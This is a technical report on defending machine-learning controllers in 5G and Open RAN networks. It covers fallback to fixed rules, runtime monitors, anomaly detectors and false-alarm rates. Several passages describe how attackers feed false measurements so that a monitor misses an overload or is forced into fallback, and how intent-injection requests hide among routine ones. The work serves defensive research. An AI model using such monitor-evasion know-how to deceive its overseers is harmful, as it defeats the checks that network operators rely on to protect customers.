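Testing may find no failures simply because nobody searched in the right place, a particular risk with hidden triggers. A robustness certificate covers only the input changes its designers included.

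Test results also don't transfer easily from published models to an operator's own. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that live systems will use private data and may have extra processing steps that outsiders can't reproduce. The operator can run the tests itself, but each time it retrains the model to keep up with changing traffic, the new model has different weak points. Earlier results may not apply to it, so the operator has to test again after every retraining.

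Hardening can't help when the model responds correctly to false data. Apruzzese and colleagues showed this with a model that divides transmission power among 20 simulated phones according to their reported positions. One phone claimed to be further from its base station than it was, and the model correctly gave it the power that a phone at that distance would need. The phone's transmission efficiency rose by about 3%, while other phones in the cell lost between 3% and 20%. Checking the reported positions would stop the attack, but the researchers warn that such checks are expensive, that attackers can defeat them and that the delay might cancel out the benefit of using a model.

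## The case for falling back to fixed rules or manual control, and why it is only a partial answer

An operator can also accept that its model will sometimes be wrong and prepare to fall back to fixed rules or manual control. Fallback appeals to network engineers because the rules already exist. Every 5G network has a standard table of priority classes and a simple way to choose a cell, and most networks still run on them.

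### What fixed rules do well

An engineer can read a fixed rule and work out what it will do in any situation, which nobody can do with a large neural network. A rule also uses few inputs, and the operator can choose ones that an attacker can't change. For example, 3GPP's rules for emergency traffic don't use packet sizes, so an attacker gains nothing by padding a download. A network that returns to these rules should carry emergency calls as well as it did before the operator installed the model.

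Fallback also makes it easier to show that a network is safe. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) describes the usual design, which combines the learned controller with a simple fallback and a monitor that hands control to the fallback when the network gets close to a dangerous state. Engineers don't have to verify the learned controller, only the fallback and the condition for switching, which are both small and deterministic. An xApp has at most a second to act, which leaves no time to examine its reasons for each decision, so Al-Eryani considers this design close to the only practical option. The design dates from the 1990s, and *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, lists flight control and spacecraft among the design's uses.

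For some functions, fallback has very little downside. If an rApp saves power by switching off cells, the fallback is to leave them on, which uses more electricity but can't overload anything. For traffic steering, the standard handover rule failed less often than the learned policy in the simulations by Natanzi and colleagues.

### Why people can't replace a fast model

Software can switch to fixed rules within one decision cycle, but people take much longer. Suppose a steering xApp makes a decision every 100 milliseconds, and the operator's staff need ten minutes to notice a problem, agree on its cause and switch the xApp off. The xApp makes 6,000 decisions in that time, or 60,000 on the shortest cycle of 10 milliseconds. Not all of these will be wrong, but a phone that the xApp has moved to an overloaded cell stays there until something moves it back.

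Staff couldn't take over the xApp's job afterwards either, since nobody can choose cells for thousands of phones ten times a second. In practice, manual control of a fast function means people choose which fixed rules apply. Only slower functions, such as some rApps, leave time for a person to approve each change.

People are still better than rules at finding the cause of an unfamiliar problem, and they have to decide when the model is safe to use again. Two large outages, neither caused by AI, show how long this can take.

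### Two outages that people had to repair

On 8 July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile, internet and home phone services nationwide for about 26 hours, affecting more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian regulator, traces the outage to a configuration error during an upgrade, when staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information some routers passed on. The resulting flood of information crashed the core routers within minutes. A risk-scoring algorithm, which the review doesn't describe as AI, had rated the change as low risk because the earlier stages of the upgrade had gone well, so the change skipped laboratory testing and higher approval.

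Rogers could see that its network was down, but took about 14 hours to find out why. The management network that engineers normally used to reach the routers depended on the failed core, so Rogers had to send people to the sites. Staff also used Rogers phones and couldn't talk to each other until the company sent them SIM cards from other operators. Engineers had made several changes that night and didn't know which one to undo. After finding the cause, they restored service gradually and limited how quickly phones could reconnect, to avoid a signalling storm.

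At the Australian operator Optus, the delay was in noticing that emergency calls were failing. During a firewall upgrade on 18 September 2025, engineers shut down equipment without first redirecting the calls that used it. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reports that ordinary calls took another path but calls to the emergency number failed. About 75% of more than 600 emergency calls through that part of the network failed over 14 hours, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. The figures come from a review that Optus commissioned from Kerry Schott, a business executive. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that about 13 hours passed before Optus and its contractor Nokia knew of the problem, and that early alerts received "only cursory attention". The outage has been linked to two deaths. The Australian regulator, ACMA, has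 taken Optus to court, alleging that it breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026).

An xApp with a 100-millisecond cycle would make about half a million decisions in 14 hours. An attack on a steering model would probably leave the staff's own phones and tools working, so they might find the cause faster than Rogers did. But they might start looking later, because an attack that slows the worst-served phones is less obvious than a total outage. It could resemble the Optus failure, in which most of the network seemed fine.

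In both outages, a fallback that should have needed no staff also failed. A phone that loses its own network can normally make emergency calls over another operator's. At Rogers, the radio sites kept transmitting after the core network had failed, so many phones didn't look for another network. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, describes a similar unresolved problem with phones in the Optus outage. A fallback designed for a complete failure may not start after a partial one.

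### Switching when the model is unsure

If people are too slow, software has to decide when to switch. It can measure the model's uncertainty and use fixed rules whenever that gets too high. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) tested this on video streaming in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The learned model, Pensieve, chooses the quality of each few-second chunk of video based on recent network conditions. The fallback is a simple rule based on how much video the player has stored.

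They compared three warning signs:

- **Unfamiliar conditions.** A detector learns what network speeds looked like during training and flags recent speeds that differ too much.
- **Disagreement about what to do.** The researchers train five copies of the model from different random starting points. If the copies prefer different actions, the situation is probably one that training didn't cover well.
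- **Disagreement about what will happen.** Five networks predict how good the video will be from now on. The software measures how far apart their predictions are.

One odd measurement shouldn't switch off the model, so the software looks at a window of recent observations and falls back only after several warnings in a row. The detector of unfamiliar conditions needed three. The other two signs are continuous numbers, so they also need a level above which the software counts the model as uncertain. To compare the three methods fairly in unfamiliar conditions, Rotman and colleagues set these levels so that all three performed equally well in familiar ones.

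The number of consecutive warnings required before the network switches to fixed rules strongly affects how often it switches needlessly. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector wrongly flags 5% of normal decisions, at random, and the model makes ten decisions a second. The probability of three false warnings in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so requiring three would cause about 100 needless switches over a day's 864,000 decisions. Requiring five would reduce this to about one every four days and delay the switch by only 0.2 seconds. In reality, false warnings tend to cluster, so the operator would have to set the number by experiment.

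Rotman and colleagues used six sets of network conditions, two from real mobile networks and four synthetic. When they trained and tested Pensieve on the same kind of conditions, it beat the simple rule every time. The versions with fallback performed in between, because they sometimes switched unnecessarily. On the 30 combinations where training and test conditions differed, the simple rule usually beat Pensieve, which sometimes did worse than choosing the quality at random. All three kinds of fallback improved on Pensieve's average across these combinations. Switching when conditions were unfamiliar was the safest. Switching when the copies disagreed about actions was the least reliable, and its average was still below that of random choice. This is possibly because several different strategies can all be good, so the copies disagree even in familiar conditions.

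The checks took between 0.5 and 4 milliseconds per decision on a desktop computer. That would fit into an xApp's cycle, though 4 milliseconds would take up a large part of the shortest cycle.

None of these tests involved an attacker. The conditions were unfamiliar because networks differ, and nobody had chosen them to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for inputs that mislead the model while resembling its training data, or inputs on which all five copies make the same mistake. *GURU* cites research showing that, even without an attacker, uncertainty estimates become less reliable as conditions move away from the training data, which is when an operator most needs them.

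Newer designs for network slicing intervene in individual decisions and leave the model running. *SafeSlice* (2025) changes an unsafe division of resources to the nearest safe one. In *FAROS* (2026), fixed rules first exclude some actions when a slice is at risk. If the learned agent's choice isn't allowed, the software replaces it with the highest-scoring allowed action. If the choice is allowed, the software overrides it only when another action scores at least 0.015 higher. If no action is allowed, the software takes a preset one. A brief mistake by the software then affects one decision instead of taking the model out of use for an hour.

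*SlicePlanner* (2026) compares the network's performance before and after each change and can restore the old setting. It also scores how often recent observations contradict the rules it has learned about the network, and if the score passes a threshold, the software explores again and rebuilds the rules. That is sensible when the network has really changed, but if the observations are false, the software responds to an attack by learning from the attacker's data, as the operator in the mobility-prediction study might have done.

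### When the monitor reads the attacker's measurements

A monitor that triggers the switch to the fallback relies on data about the state of the network, and much of that data comes from phones. Al-Eryani studied what happens when some of it is false. In the study, the learned controller balances load between cells. The monitor has to switch to the fallback before any cell is nearly full, because the fallback needs time to bring the load down and may otherwise be too late to prevent an overload.

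Suppose a safe state and an overloaded one differ in only four measurements. The cells are overloaded, but an attacker controls two of the four measurements and sets them to their safe values. Two measurements now fit the safe state and two fit the overloaded one. The monitor has to allow for up to two false measurements, so either state could have produced these readings, and more computing power or a better detector wouldn't show which one did.

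More generally, if an attacker controls q measurements, the monitor is guaranteed to recognise danger only if removing any 2q measurements still leaves enough to show whether the network is safe. This condition is exact only for measurements without random noise, which makes danger harder to recognise.

Al-Eryani simulated six cells in a ring, with six measurements from phones and two from counters inside the base stations that phones can't falsify. The network could tolerate one false measurement, but the attack used two, and the attacker could also influence the learned controller, for example through a compromised app. A monitor that used the attacker's preferred explanation of the measurements never switched to the fallback, although the load passed the safe limit at step 16. A cautious monitor, which switches if any possible explanation implies danger, did so at step 13 and kept the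 network safe. An ordinary monitor that found the best fit to all the measurements switched at step 14 and also kept the network safe, so the attack doesn't defeat every monitor in common use.

The attack also requires precise knowledge of how load moves between the cells. When the attacker's model of the network was wrong by 1%, the false measurements were detectable in 92% of simulated attempts. With an error of 0.5%, they were detectable in 76%.

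With a third trustworthy counter, the monitor could work out the state of all six cells from the counters alone, so it could tolerate false values in every measurement from phones. An operator can check before deployment whether its own counters are enough. The exact numbers apply only to this small, simplified network, and the results don't cover a compromised base station. In an attack like APATE, where the owner of a cell sends false reports, the counters in that cell might be false too.

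### An attacker who wants the model switched off

The cautious monitor keeps the network safe by switching to the fallback whenever there might be danger. An attacker who can change the measurements or the load enough can therefore force the switch at will. Al-Eryani concludes that no monitor using the same measurements can prevent this. The attacker can no longer cause a hidden overload but can still stop the network from using its model.

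How much that matters depends on how much better the model is than the rules. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' simulation, the steering xApp's coverage rate was 54% higher than that of the strongest-signal rule, so switching to the rule would lower it by 1 − 1/1.54, or about 35%. The table compares this loss with those from the attacks described earlier:

| What happens | Loss of coverage rate |
|---|---|
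| Jammer with full knowledge of the model, limited power | about 13% |
| Strongest jamming tested | up to 25% |
| **Switch to the strongest-signal rule** | **about 35%** |
| Compromised app that alters the model's inputs | 48% |

An operator that switched to the rule whenever it detected jamming would harm its customers more than the jammer did. A jammer that knew this could nearly triple the damage by making the attack easy to detect. Fallback would be worthwhile only against the compromised app. These results come from one small simulation, and the rule did somewhat better when measurements were noisy, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, the operator should set the threshold for fallback by how much harm an attack is doing, rather than switch whenever it detects one.

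Waiting before switching back doesn't solve the problem. If the operator leaves the model off for half an hour after each alarm, an attacker can keep it off all day by causing just two alarms an hour. With a shorter wait, the network may switch back and forth between the model and the fallback, and phones may change cells each time.

The loss can also cause the operator to break promises to customers. Suppose a cell can carry 100 megabits per second and the operator has promised three slices 40 each. A model can meet these promises by moving capacity to whichever slice needs it, as long as all three aren't busy at once. A fixed equal split gives each slice about 33, so a slice that needs its full 40 falls short even if the other two are almost idle. To keep its promises during fallback, the operator can promise only what the fixed rules can deliver, which gives up part of the benefit of using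 a model.

An attacker can also overload the fallback with real, truthfully reported traffic. Al-Eryani tested this with a group of phones in one cell. The fallback coped with two extra sessions per time period but not with five. The monitor switched to the fallback in time, but the fallback couldn't move enough load away.

### Fixed rules have worst cases too

Adversarial inputs are still possible when a rule replaces a model, because rules also respond to traffic. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaOpt, a program that searches for the inputs on which a rule does worst compared with the best possible solution. Namyar and colleagues tried it on a rule that Microsoft uses in its wide-area network, which connects distant sites. The rule saves a lot of computing time by sending every small demand for capacity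 along the shortest path, then calculating the best routes for only the large ones.

In their example, a short path runs from site 1 through site 2 to site 3, and each of its two links can carry 100 units. A longer path from 1 to 3 avoids site 2 and can carry 50. The network has to deliver 100 units from 1 to 2, 100 from 2 to 3, and 50 from 1 to 3. The best solution sends the 50 over the longer path and delivers all 250 units. The rule treats 50 as a small demand and puts it on the short path. That leaves only 50 units on each short link for the two large demands, so the network delivers 150 in total, 40% less than the best solution.

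On a large network, MetaOpt found demands for which the rule fell short of the best solution by 33.9% of the network's total capacity. The gap shrank by less than one percentage point when the researchers allowed only realistic demands, in which few pairs of sites exchange traffic. But they could see that the rule was sending small demands along long paths. They changed it to use the shortest path only if that path had few enough links, which cut the gap by a factor of 12.5. An operator can therefore test and harden a rule much as it would a model, and the repair may be a single condition that an engineer can read.

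MetaOpt compared the rule with a perfect solution, not with a learned model. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared rules with learned models for congestion control, the software that decides how fast a sender transmits so that it fills a connection without flooding it. They trained an adversary to vary the connection's capacity between 1 and 96 megabits per second so that as little of it as possible was used. They limited how abruptly the capacity could change, and required delays to stay at least as high as normal so that a controller couldn't look bad just for keeping queues short. The baseline was random variation within the same limits.

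| Controller | Type | Capacity used, random variation | Capacity used, worst variation | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Learned | 90% | 83% | 7 |
| Orca | Learned | 96% | 83% | 12 |
| Vegas | Fixed rules | 65% | 48% | 17 |
| Illinois | Fixed rules | 99% | 80% | 18 |
| Cubic | Fixed rules | 95% | 76% | 19 |
| LP | Fixed rules | 86% | 56% | 30 |

The learned controllers lost less because they responded faster when capacity changed. They also changed their sending rate much more sharply, so their advantage didn't come from caution. Illinois, the best of the fixed-rule controllers, was closer to them than the losses suggest. It still used 80% of the capacity in its worst case, about 3 points less than the learned controllers. LP lost the most, but this was partly by design, since it is meant for background traffic that gives way to everything else.

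### How far these results apply to 5G

The Microsoft rule does the same kind of job as the software that chooses paths between an operator's radio sites and its core. But there are often few alternative paths to a radio site, so a rule has fewer chances to choose badly. An attacker would also have to control demand between several sites at once. The more likely danger is that ordinary traffic happens to form a bad pattern just after the operator has switched off its model.

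Congestion control is further from 5G steering decisions. It runs on the sender's device or server and mostly affects one connection, whereas a steering model affects every phone in an area. The CCLab tests used an emulated link, not a 5G radio network, and the adversary changed the real capacity instead of falsifying measurements. Chen and colleagues didn't assume that a deliberate attacker would change the capacity this way. Their result refutes the general claim that fixed rules are more robust than learned models. But it doesn't show that learned models are more robust in 5G, since a simple rule usually beat Pensieve in unfamiliar conditions, and the standard handover rule did better than a learned policy in simulated steering.

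A fallback's resistance to attack probably depends more on its inputs than on whether its decision procedure was handwritten or learned. A rule that chooses the least loaded cell relies on load reports, so a cell that falsifies its reports can mislead the rule as easily as it can mislead a model. Padding and false measurements do not affect a rule that gives priority to authorised emergency calls, because that rule relies on the core's own records. An operator choosing a fallback should therefore look first for rules that rely on such records.

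### Smaller fallbacks, reserved capacity and drills

Supporters of fallback can answer several of these objections by limiting it to the model or cell under suspicion. If an operator suspects an attack on the power-saving rApp, it can keep the cells on and leave the steering model running. If one cell's reports look wrong, it can stop steering phones towards that cell and keep using the model elsewhere. The network then loses much less capacity, and the attacker gains much less by forcing the switch. *AI-Native Open RAN* (2026), a research roadmap, similarly treats replacing the model as one of several responses to uncertainty, alongside more cautious behaviour and intervention from a higher level. None of these measures would stop a forged rule in the UPF, which takes effect regardless of who or what makes the original decision.

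Reserving capacity for emergency traffic protects the most important calls without anyone having to notice an attack. In the earlier example, five padded downloads overfilled a cell's 20 megabits per second of priority capacity, of which calls needed 15. If the operator had reserved 15 for calls that the core had authorised, the downloads would have competed for the other 5 and the calls would have been unaffected. Other traffic could use the reserved capacity when it was idle, as long as the base station took it back immediately when a call needed it. The reservation has to be a fixed limit that the model can't change. But a reservation can't help a caller whose phone fails to reach any working network, as happened to many people in the Rogers and Optus outages.

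Regular drills are the best remedy for slow human responses. After the Rogers outage, Xona Partners recommended that operators practise responding to failures, give critical staff a second means of communication, keep the management network separate and restore earlier settings automatically. It also wanted Rogers to test emergency calls over other networks with its radio sites working and its core down, as they were in the outage. According to *Telecom* (2024), a letter from the Canadian regulator CRTC, Rogers has confirmed that it carried out all the measures.

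An operator could run a drill by switching off the steering model in one district and watching how well the fixed rules handle the traffic. Operators will be tempted to do this at night, when few customers would notice a problem, but the network has plenty of spare capacity then, so the drill would show only that the switch works. To find out whether the rules can carry the load, the operator also has to try them at a busy hour, starting with a few cells and with staff ready to turn the model back on.

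## The case for watching the network in real time

A fallback needs something to trigger it, and robustness tests can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of. Supporters of real-time monitoring argue that an operator can catch such attacks by their effects, because an attacker who wants something from the network has to change what it does. For example, one cell might attract more phones than usual, or a slice might suddenly need extra capacity. An operator that knows the normal figures can notice the change without knowing how the attacker caused it.

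The alternative is to look for signs of known attacks. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that checks each message a base station sends to the near-real-time controller against patterns from 100 known attacks. The tool found every malicious message in the tests, but those messages carried the same known patterns. It would miss a new attack until somebody had studied it and added its pattern. The University of Surrey's *AI-powered defence system stops 5G cyber-attacks in a fraction of a second* adds that attackers often imitate normal traffic or escalate slowly, which also makes fixed warning signs less useful.

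An operator who watches for the effects of attacks will miss an attack if they track the wrong figures, such as total capacity during Balakrishnan and colleagues' attack on traffic steering. They will also miss it if its effects look like normal traffic, since phones also crowd into one cell during a football match.

### How a detector works, step by step

Dodia, Yarter and colleagues, in *5G ONAP Anomaly Detection Projects*, describe a detector they built at the Georgia Tech Research Institute for an attack on network slices. A group of phones crowds onto one slice until the network starts extra computing capacity. The phones then move to other slices, wait for the network to shut that capacity down, and return. The operator keeps paying to start and stop capacity, and other users may be unable to connect while the phones crowd a slice. The hostile phones have permission to use every slice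 they join, so the core receives no invalid requests that it could reject.

The researchers simulated 180 phones on six slices, with about 50 of the phones under the attacker's control. Their detector works as follows:

1. The software collects data every five seconds. The core supplies figures such as the number of sessions on each slice, and the radio equipment supplies data rates and packet counts for each phone. The software needs both sources because the core's figures can show that a slice is under attack, but not which phones are responsible.
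2. It turns the data into features. Some counters only go up, such as the total number of sessions ever created, so the software calculates how much they rose in the latest interval. It also groups 24 samples into a two-minute sequence, long enough to include a full cycle of the attack. A single sample would look like any other busy moment.
3. A model learns what normal sequences look like.
4. The model scores new sequences by how far they depart from normal. It scores the slices first. If one looks abnormal, it scores only the phones that were active on that slice, which saves work and avoids some false alarms.
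5. The software compares each phone's score with a threshold. The researchers set this at the average score of harmless data plus three standard deviations. They were willing to miss some hostile phones, because removing enough of the others stops the attack.
6. The software passes the identity of each phone above the threshold to a separate program, which responds, for example by banning the phone.

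The detector wrongly flagged about 11% of harmless cases and missed about 14% of hostile ones. The 11% is odd for a threshold of three standard deviations above the average, because at most 10% of any set of scores can be that far above its own average. Either the figure comes from a different threshold, or the harmless phones in the test behaved differently from those the researchers used to set the threshold. A change in behaviour would be more worrying, because a live network changes much more from month to month than a laboratory does.

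The two-minute sequence also makes the detector slow. It can recognise the attack only after most of a cycle has already happened.

### An autoencoder with three numbers

This detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the input from them. Because it is trained on normal data, it rebuilds normal records well and records unlike them less accurately. The difference between a record and its rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error, serves as the anomaly score.

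Suppose a detector receives three numbers from a cell, each on a scale from 0 to 10: how many phones are connected, how much data the cell carries and how much of its airtime is in use. In normal operation, they rise and fall together. The simplest autoencoder for such data compresses the three numbers into their average, then rebuilds the record by writing the average three times. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the original numbers and m is their average, then

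error = [(x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² + (x₃ − m)²] / 3.

| What the cell reports | Phones, data, airtime | Rebuilt record | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest report at a busy time | 7, 8, 9 | 8, 8, 8 | 0.67 |
| A false report that understates airtime | 8, 8, 2 | 6, 6, 6 | 8 |
| A false report that understates everything | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |

With a threshold of 2, the detector accepts the honest report and raises an alarm when the cell understates only its airtime. Separate limits on each measurement would have missed that false report, because a reading of 8 is normal at noon and a reading of 2 is normal at night, and only their combination is unusual.

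The autoencoder misses a false report that understates every measurement, because that report looks exactly like an honest one from a quiet cell. A real autoencoder handles many more measurements and learns how to compress them, but it has the same problem with a false report whose measurements are consistent with each other.

### What the other cells add

Aizikovich and colleagues built a detector called MARRS to catch the false reports in their own APATE attack, in which a cell exaggerates its service to attract phones. MARRS has a separate detector for each cell, with two autoencoder stages. This makes sense because normal activity differs between a cell beside a railway station and one in a suburb. Each detector also receives context calculated by averaging data from all the other cells.

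In the three-number example, the context could be a fourth number, the average load on the other cells. If that average is 8 while the dishonest cell reports 2, 2 and 2, the full record is 2, 2, 2, 8. Its average is 3.5, and the error rises from 0 to 6.75, well above the threshold. At night, when the other cells also average 2, the same report passes. Context helps because the owner of one cell can falsify its own report but not its neighbours' reports.

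This protection weakens if one company owns several cells and falsifies all their reports. In a network of six cells, each cell is compared with the average of the other five, so each additional dishonest cell makes up a fifth of that average. An honest report can also look suspicious, for example when an office district is empty on a public holiday and the shopping streets are full.

The researchers trained MARRS on 10,531 records of normal operation from their six-cell simulation. It then classified reports with 99.2% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.978. It caught all the false reports, but about one in 24 of its alarms was a false alarm.

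That is a strong result, but the same team designed the attack and the detector and tested them in simulation. The team also chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, which can't be calculated without examples of the attack. So although MARRS learned only from normal data, its published accuracy depends partly on knowing what the attack looks like. An operator facing a new attack would have no examples of it and would have to set the threshold from normal data alone, as Dodia and colleagues did, and might get a worse balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

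### Checking measurements before other apps use them

Detection is most useful if it stops false data before a steering model acts on it. Alongside their tool for known patterns, Alimohammadi and colleagues built an xApp that sits between the base stations and the other apps. It collects measurements about each phone, checks them and stores only those that pass. The other apps read from this store. An app that can't wait for the checks may still take measurements straight from the base stations, but without this protection.

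The checking model is an LSTM, a kind of neural network that keeps track of earlier values in a sequence. It processes ten records at a time, which include data rates, packet counts and the amount of radio capacity used. The researchers tested it on a commercial network emulator with three base stations and 50 phones. An attacker on the link to the controller inflated some phones' measurements by roughly 20% to 50%. The detector caught between 98.0% and 99.4% of the false records and wrongly flagged only 0.01% to 0.02% of the honest ones.

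Each record takes 0.15 milliseconds to check, so checking 1,000 phones takes about 150 milliseconds. That is fast enough for reports that arrive once a second, as they did in the test. An app on a 10-millisecond cycle could check only about 66 phones.

These detection rates may be optimistic for a new kind of attack. The researchers added false values to their dataset and trained the model on 80% of the data, so it may have learned from the same kind of attack it was later tested on. According to Al-Eryani, this method detected between 62% and 99% of attacks in an earlier study, depending on how far the attacker inflated the values. This kind of detector cannot catch an attacker who creates real load instead of inventing it, because that attacker sends no false values.

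The same team also tested a way to detect tampering with the apps themselves. The controller sends an app a random number, and the app combines it with the contents of its own memory to calculate a short code. The controller does the same calculation with a trusted copy of the app. If someone has altered the running app, the two codes differ. This check caught every alteration in the tests. It would not catch an app that was already hostile when the operator installed it, because the trusted copy would be hostile too.

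### A live copy of the network

*TwinGuard* (Gupta, O'Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) combines monitoring with an automatic response. It uses a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network that updates every few milliseconds. A reinforcement-learning model uses the copy to predict suspicious behaviour and shut down attacks.

The team tested TwinGuard in a simulated Open RAN network with several cells, and in a virtual 5G core built with open-source software. The tests included two flooding attacks. One sent fake signals to overwhelm the system that moves phones between cells, and the other used a hostile app to flood the controller with data requests. TwinGuard detected and blocked attacks in under 100 milliseconds in both environments, according to the University of Surrey, where Gupta works. Gupta puts the time at under 10 milliseconds, and the university doesn't explain the difference. Even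 if TwinGuard took 100 milliseconds to respond, an xApp on the shortest cycle would make only about ten decisions in that time.

A flood is easier to notice than most attacks on models because the number of messages jumps, which does not happen when a cell reports slightly better service than it provides. TwinGuard is therefore good evidence that software can respond quickly enough, but weak evidence that it can detect subtle manipulation.

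The university also doesn't give the number of false alarms, and speed means little without it. A system that blocked every burst of handovers would stop this attack very quickly, but it would also cut off passengers on a train moving from one cell to the next. The *Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (2026) lists what a convincing test of such a defence should include: labelled attacks, a definite response, counts of detections and false alarms, the time until the response takes effect, and the amount of harmless traffic lost.

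An operator can also use a twin to try out a response without disturbing real customers. But the twin is only as accurate as the data it receives. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026), a review of threats and defences, warns that false or delayed data can make the twin drift from the real network and give a wrong estimate of the risk. If a cell's false reports went into the twin unchecked, the twin would show spare capacity that did not exist.

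### Judging requests in sequence

Some attacks are easier to see in a series of events than in any single one. In some designs for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, an operator states the outcome it wants and software turns this request into network policy. An attacker with stolen credentials for submitting such requests could hide malicious ones, such as a request to redirect traffic, among routine updates. Markovic (2026), in *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks*, reports on a study in which researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs tried to detect such attacks.

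The researchers compared an earlier detector that judges one request at a time with two that judge sequences of up to six requests. They expected the timing of requests to reveal attackers, so they tested four patterns: a steady average pace, random timing, speeding up and slowing down.

| Detector | What it learned from | Malicious cases or runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | (an earlier method) | Roughly half to 60% |
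| Runs of requests | Labelled safe and malicious examples | Three-quarters to 96%, depending on the pattern |
| Runs of requests | Normal activity only | The most of any method in three patterns, but only about two-thirds at a steady pace |

The detector trained only on normal activity is the most relevant to unknown attacks, and its success in three of the four patterns is encouraging. It did poorly when requests came at a steady pace, which is a problem because an attacker can easily send them that way.

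The researchers built the dataset of 1,100 requests themselves, partly with a language model. It includes variants of 20 basic attacks. A simple search for 88 suspicious terms caught only about 10% of the malicious requests, so the attacks were at least not obvious from their wording.

The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of sequences. The researchers started with 200 malicious requests (20 attacks and nine variants of each). To imitate ambiguous cases, they relabelled 40 of these as benign and 90 benign requests as malicious. That left 250 requests labelled malicious, of which only 160 were real attacks. If the researchers also used these labels for scoring, a detector that recognised every real attack and nothing else would have scored only 64%. The single-request detector scored up to 60%, which may have been close to the best possible from content alone.

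Longer runs also give a detector more chances to catch an attack. If it recognised each malicious request 55% of the time, independently, it would catch about 80% of the runs that contained two. But a flagged run doesn't show which request is malicious, so a person has to review up to six requests. That is reasonable for policy changes, which can wait a few minutes, but would be far too slow for an xApp.

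### What an alarm can trigger

An alarm protects nobody until something happens as a result, and every response has a price when the alarm is false:

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|
| Reject one report | The steering model works from slightly older data |
| Slow down a device | The user keeps a connection, but a worse one |
| Remove a device from one slice | The user loses that service but can use other slices |
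| Ban a device | The user loses all service |
| Block a base station's messages to the controller | The controller can't properly manage that station's cells |
| Switch to fallback | Everyone in the area depends on fixed rules |
| Call an engineer | Users notice nothing, but staff lose time and may take the next alarm less seriously |

Dodia and colleagues chose to ban hostile phones because milder measures leave part of the core exposed. A slowed-down phone can still jump between slices, and a phone without permission for a slice can still make the core process its requests. But if the 11% false-alarm rate applied to each of the 130 or so harmless phones in their test, the system would ban about 14. The researchers suggest starting with a short ban and lengthening it if the behaviour continues, so that a phone banned by mistake soon gets its service back.

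Alimohammadi and colleagues propose responding to false measurements according to the size of the deviation. The software drops all suspicious data, also alerts the administrators if the deviation is moderate, and blocks the base station's messages as well if it is large. They tested only whether the software could drop the data. Under their example policy, a small deviation does not trigger an alert, so a cell could send slightly exaggerated measurements for months without anyone being told. An operator could fix this by counting the rejected reports from each cell and alerting staff when the total is unusually high.

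In a shared network, if the software wrongly rejects reports from a partner's cell, the steering model may send fewer phones to that cell, and the partner loses income. The operator would need to keep each rejected report and the reason for rejecting it, so that the partner could challenge the decision.

Switching to fallback affects the most people and can do more harm than the attack itself, so one suspicious report from one cell doesn't justify it.

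Calling an engineer works only if the engineer acts in time. In the Optus outage, early alerts went almost unheeded. An advisory group to the US Federal Communications Commission warned in April 2026 that the complexity of 6G could make threats harder to detect and respond to in real time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *6G Could Introduce New Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Report Finds* (2026).

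The telecoms industry is working on automatic responses for this reason. In *Combining cyber awareness and digital twins for autonomous operations*, the industry association TM Forum describes its project, which uses a digital twin to work out which services a threat affects and then responds without waiting for staff. The project is a proof of concept, so it is evidence of what operators want but doesn't show how well such a system protects a live network.

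An operator can set a different threshold for each response. In the three-number example, an error above 2 could be enough to reject a report, since wrongly rejecting one does little harm. The operator might stop steering phones towards the cell only if the error stayed above 6 for a minute, and fall back to fixed rules across the area only if this happened at several cells at once and customers' service was also getting worse. Software could take each of these steps immediately, and an engineer could then decide whether to reverse it.

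## Whether detectors hold up against false alarms and attackers who adapt

Automatic responses are safe only if most alarms are right, but even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Because attacks are rare, a small error rate on harmless traffic can produce far more alarms than the attacks do. Published tests tend to understate this problem because they contain a much higher proportion of attacks than live traffic does. They also often use attackers who don't try to avoid detection.

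### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector scores 1,000,000 windows of traffic a day, about what 3,500 cells produce at one window every five minutes, and 100 of these windows are malicious. If the detector catches 99% of the malicious windows and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it raises 99 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about 2% of alarms are real. If each alarm took five minutes to check, the operator would need more than 50 people on eight-hour shifts every day.

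In general, if r is the share of windows that are malicious, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of harmless windows that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are real = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f).

When attacks are a tiny share of traffic (r), the false-alarm rate (f) matters much more than the detection rate (d). In the example, catching every attack would add one true alarm, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 2,500 false ones.

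*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught all 20 could wrongly flag only about one record in 100,000. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach this level, and thought that security staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore all alarms. More recently, the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reported that only about 0.01% of daily alerts in one large security operation were linked to a real attack.

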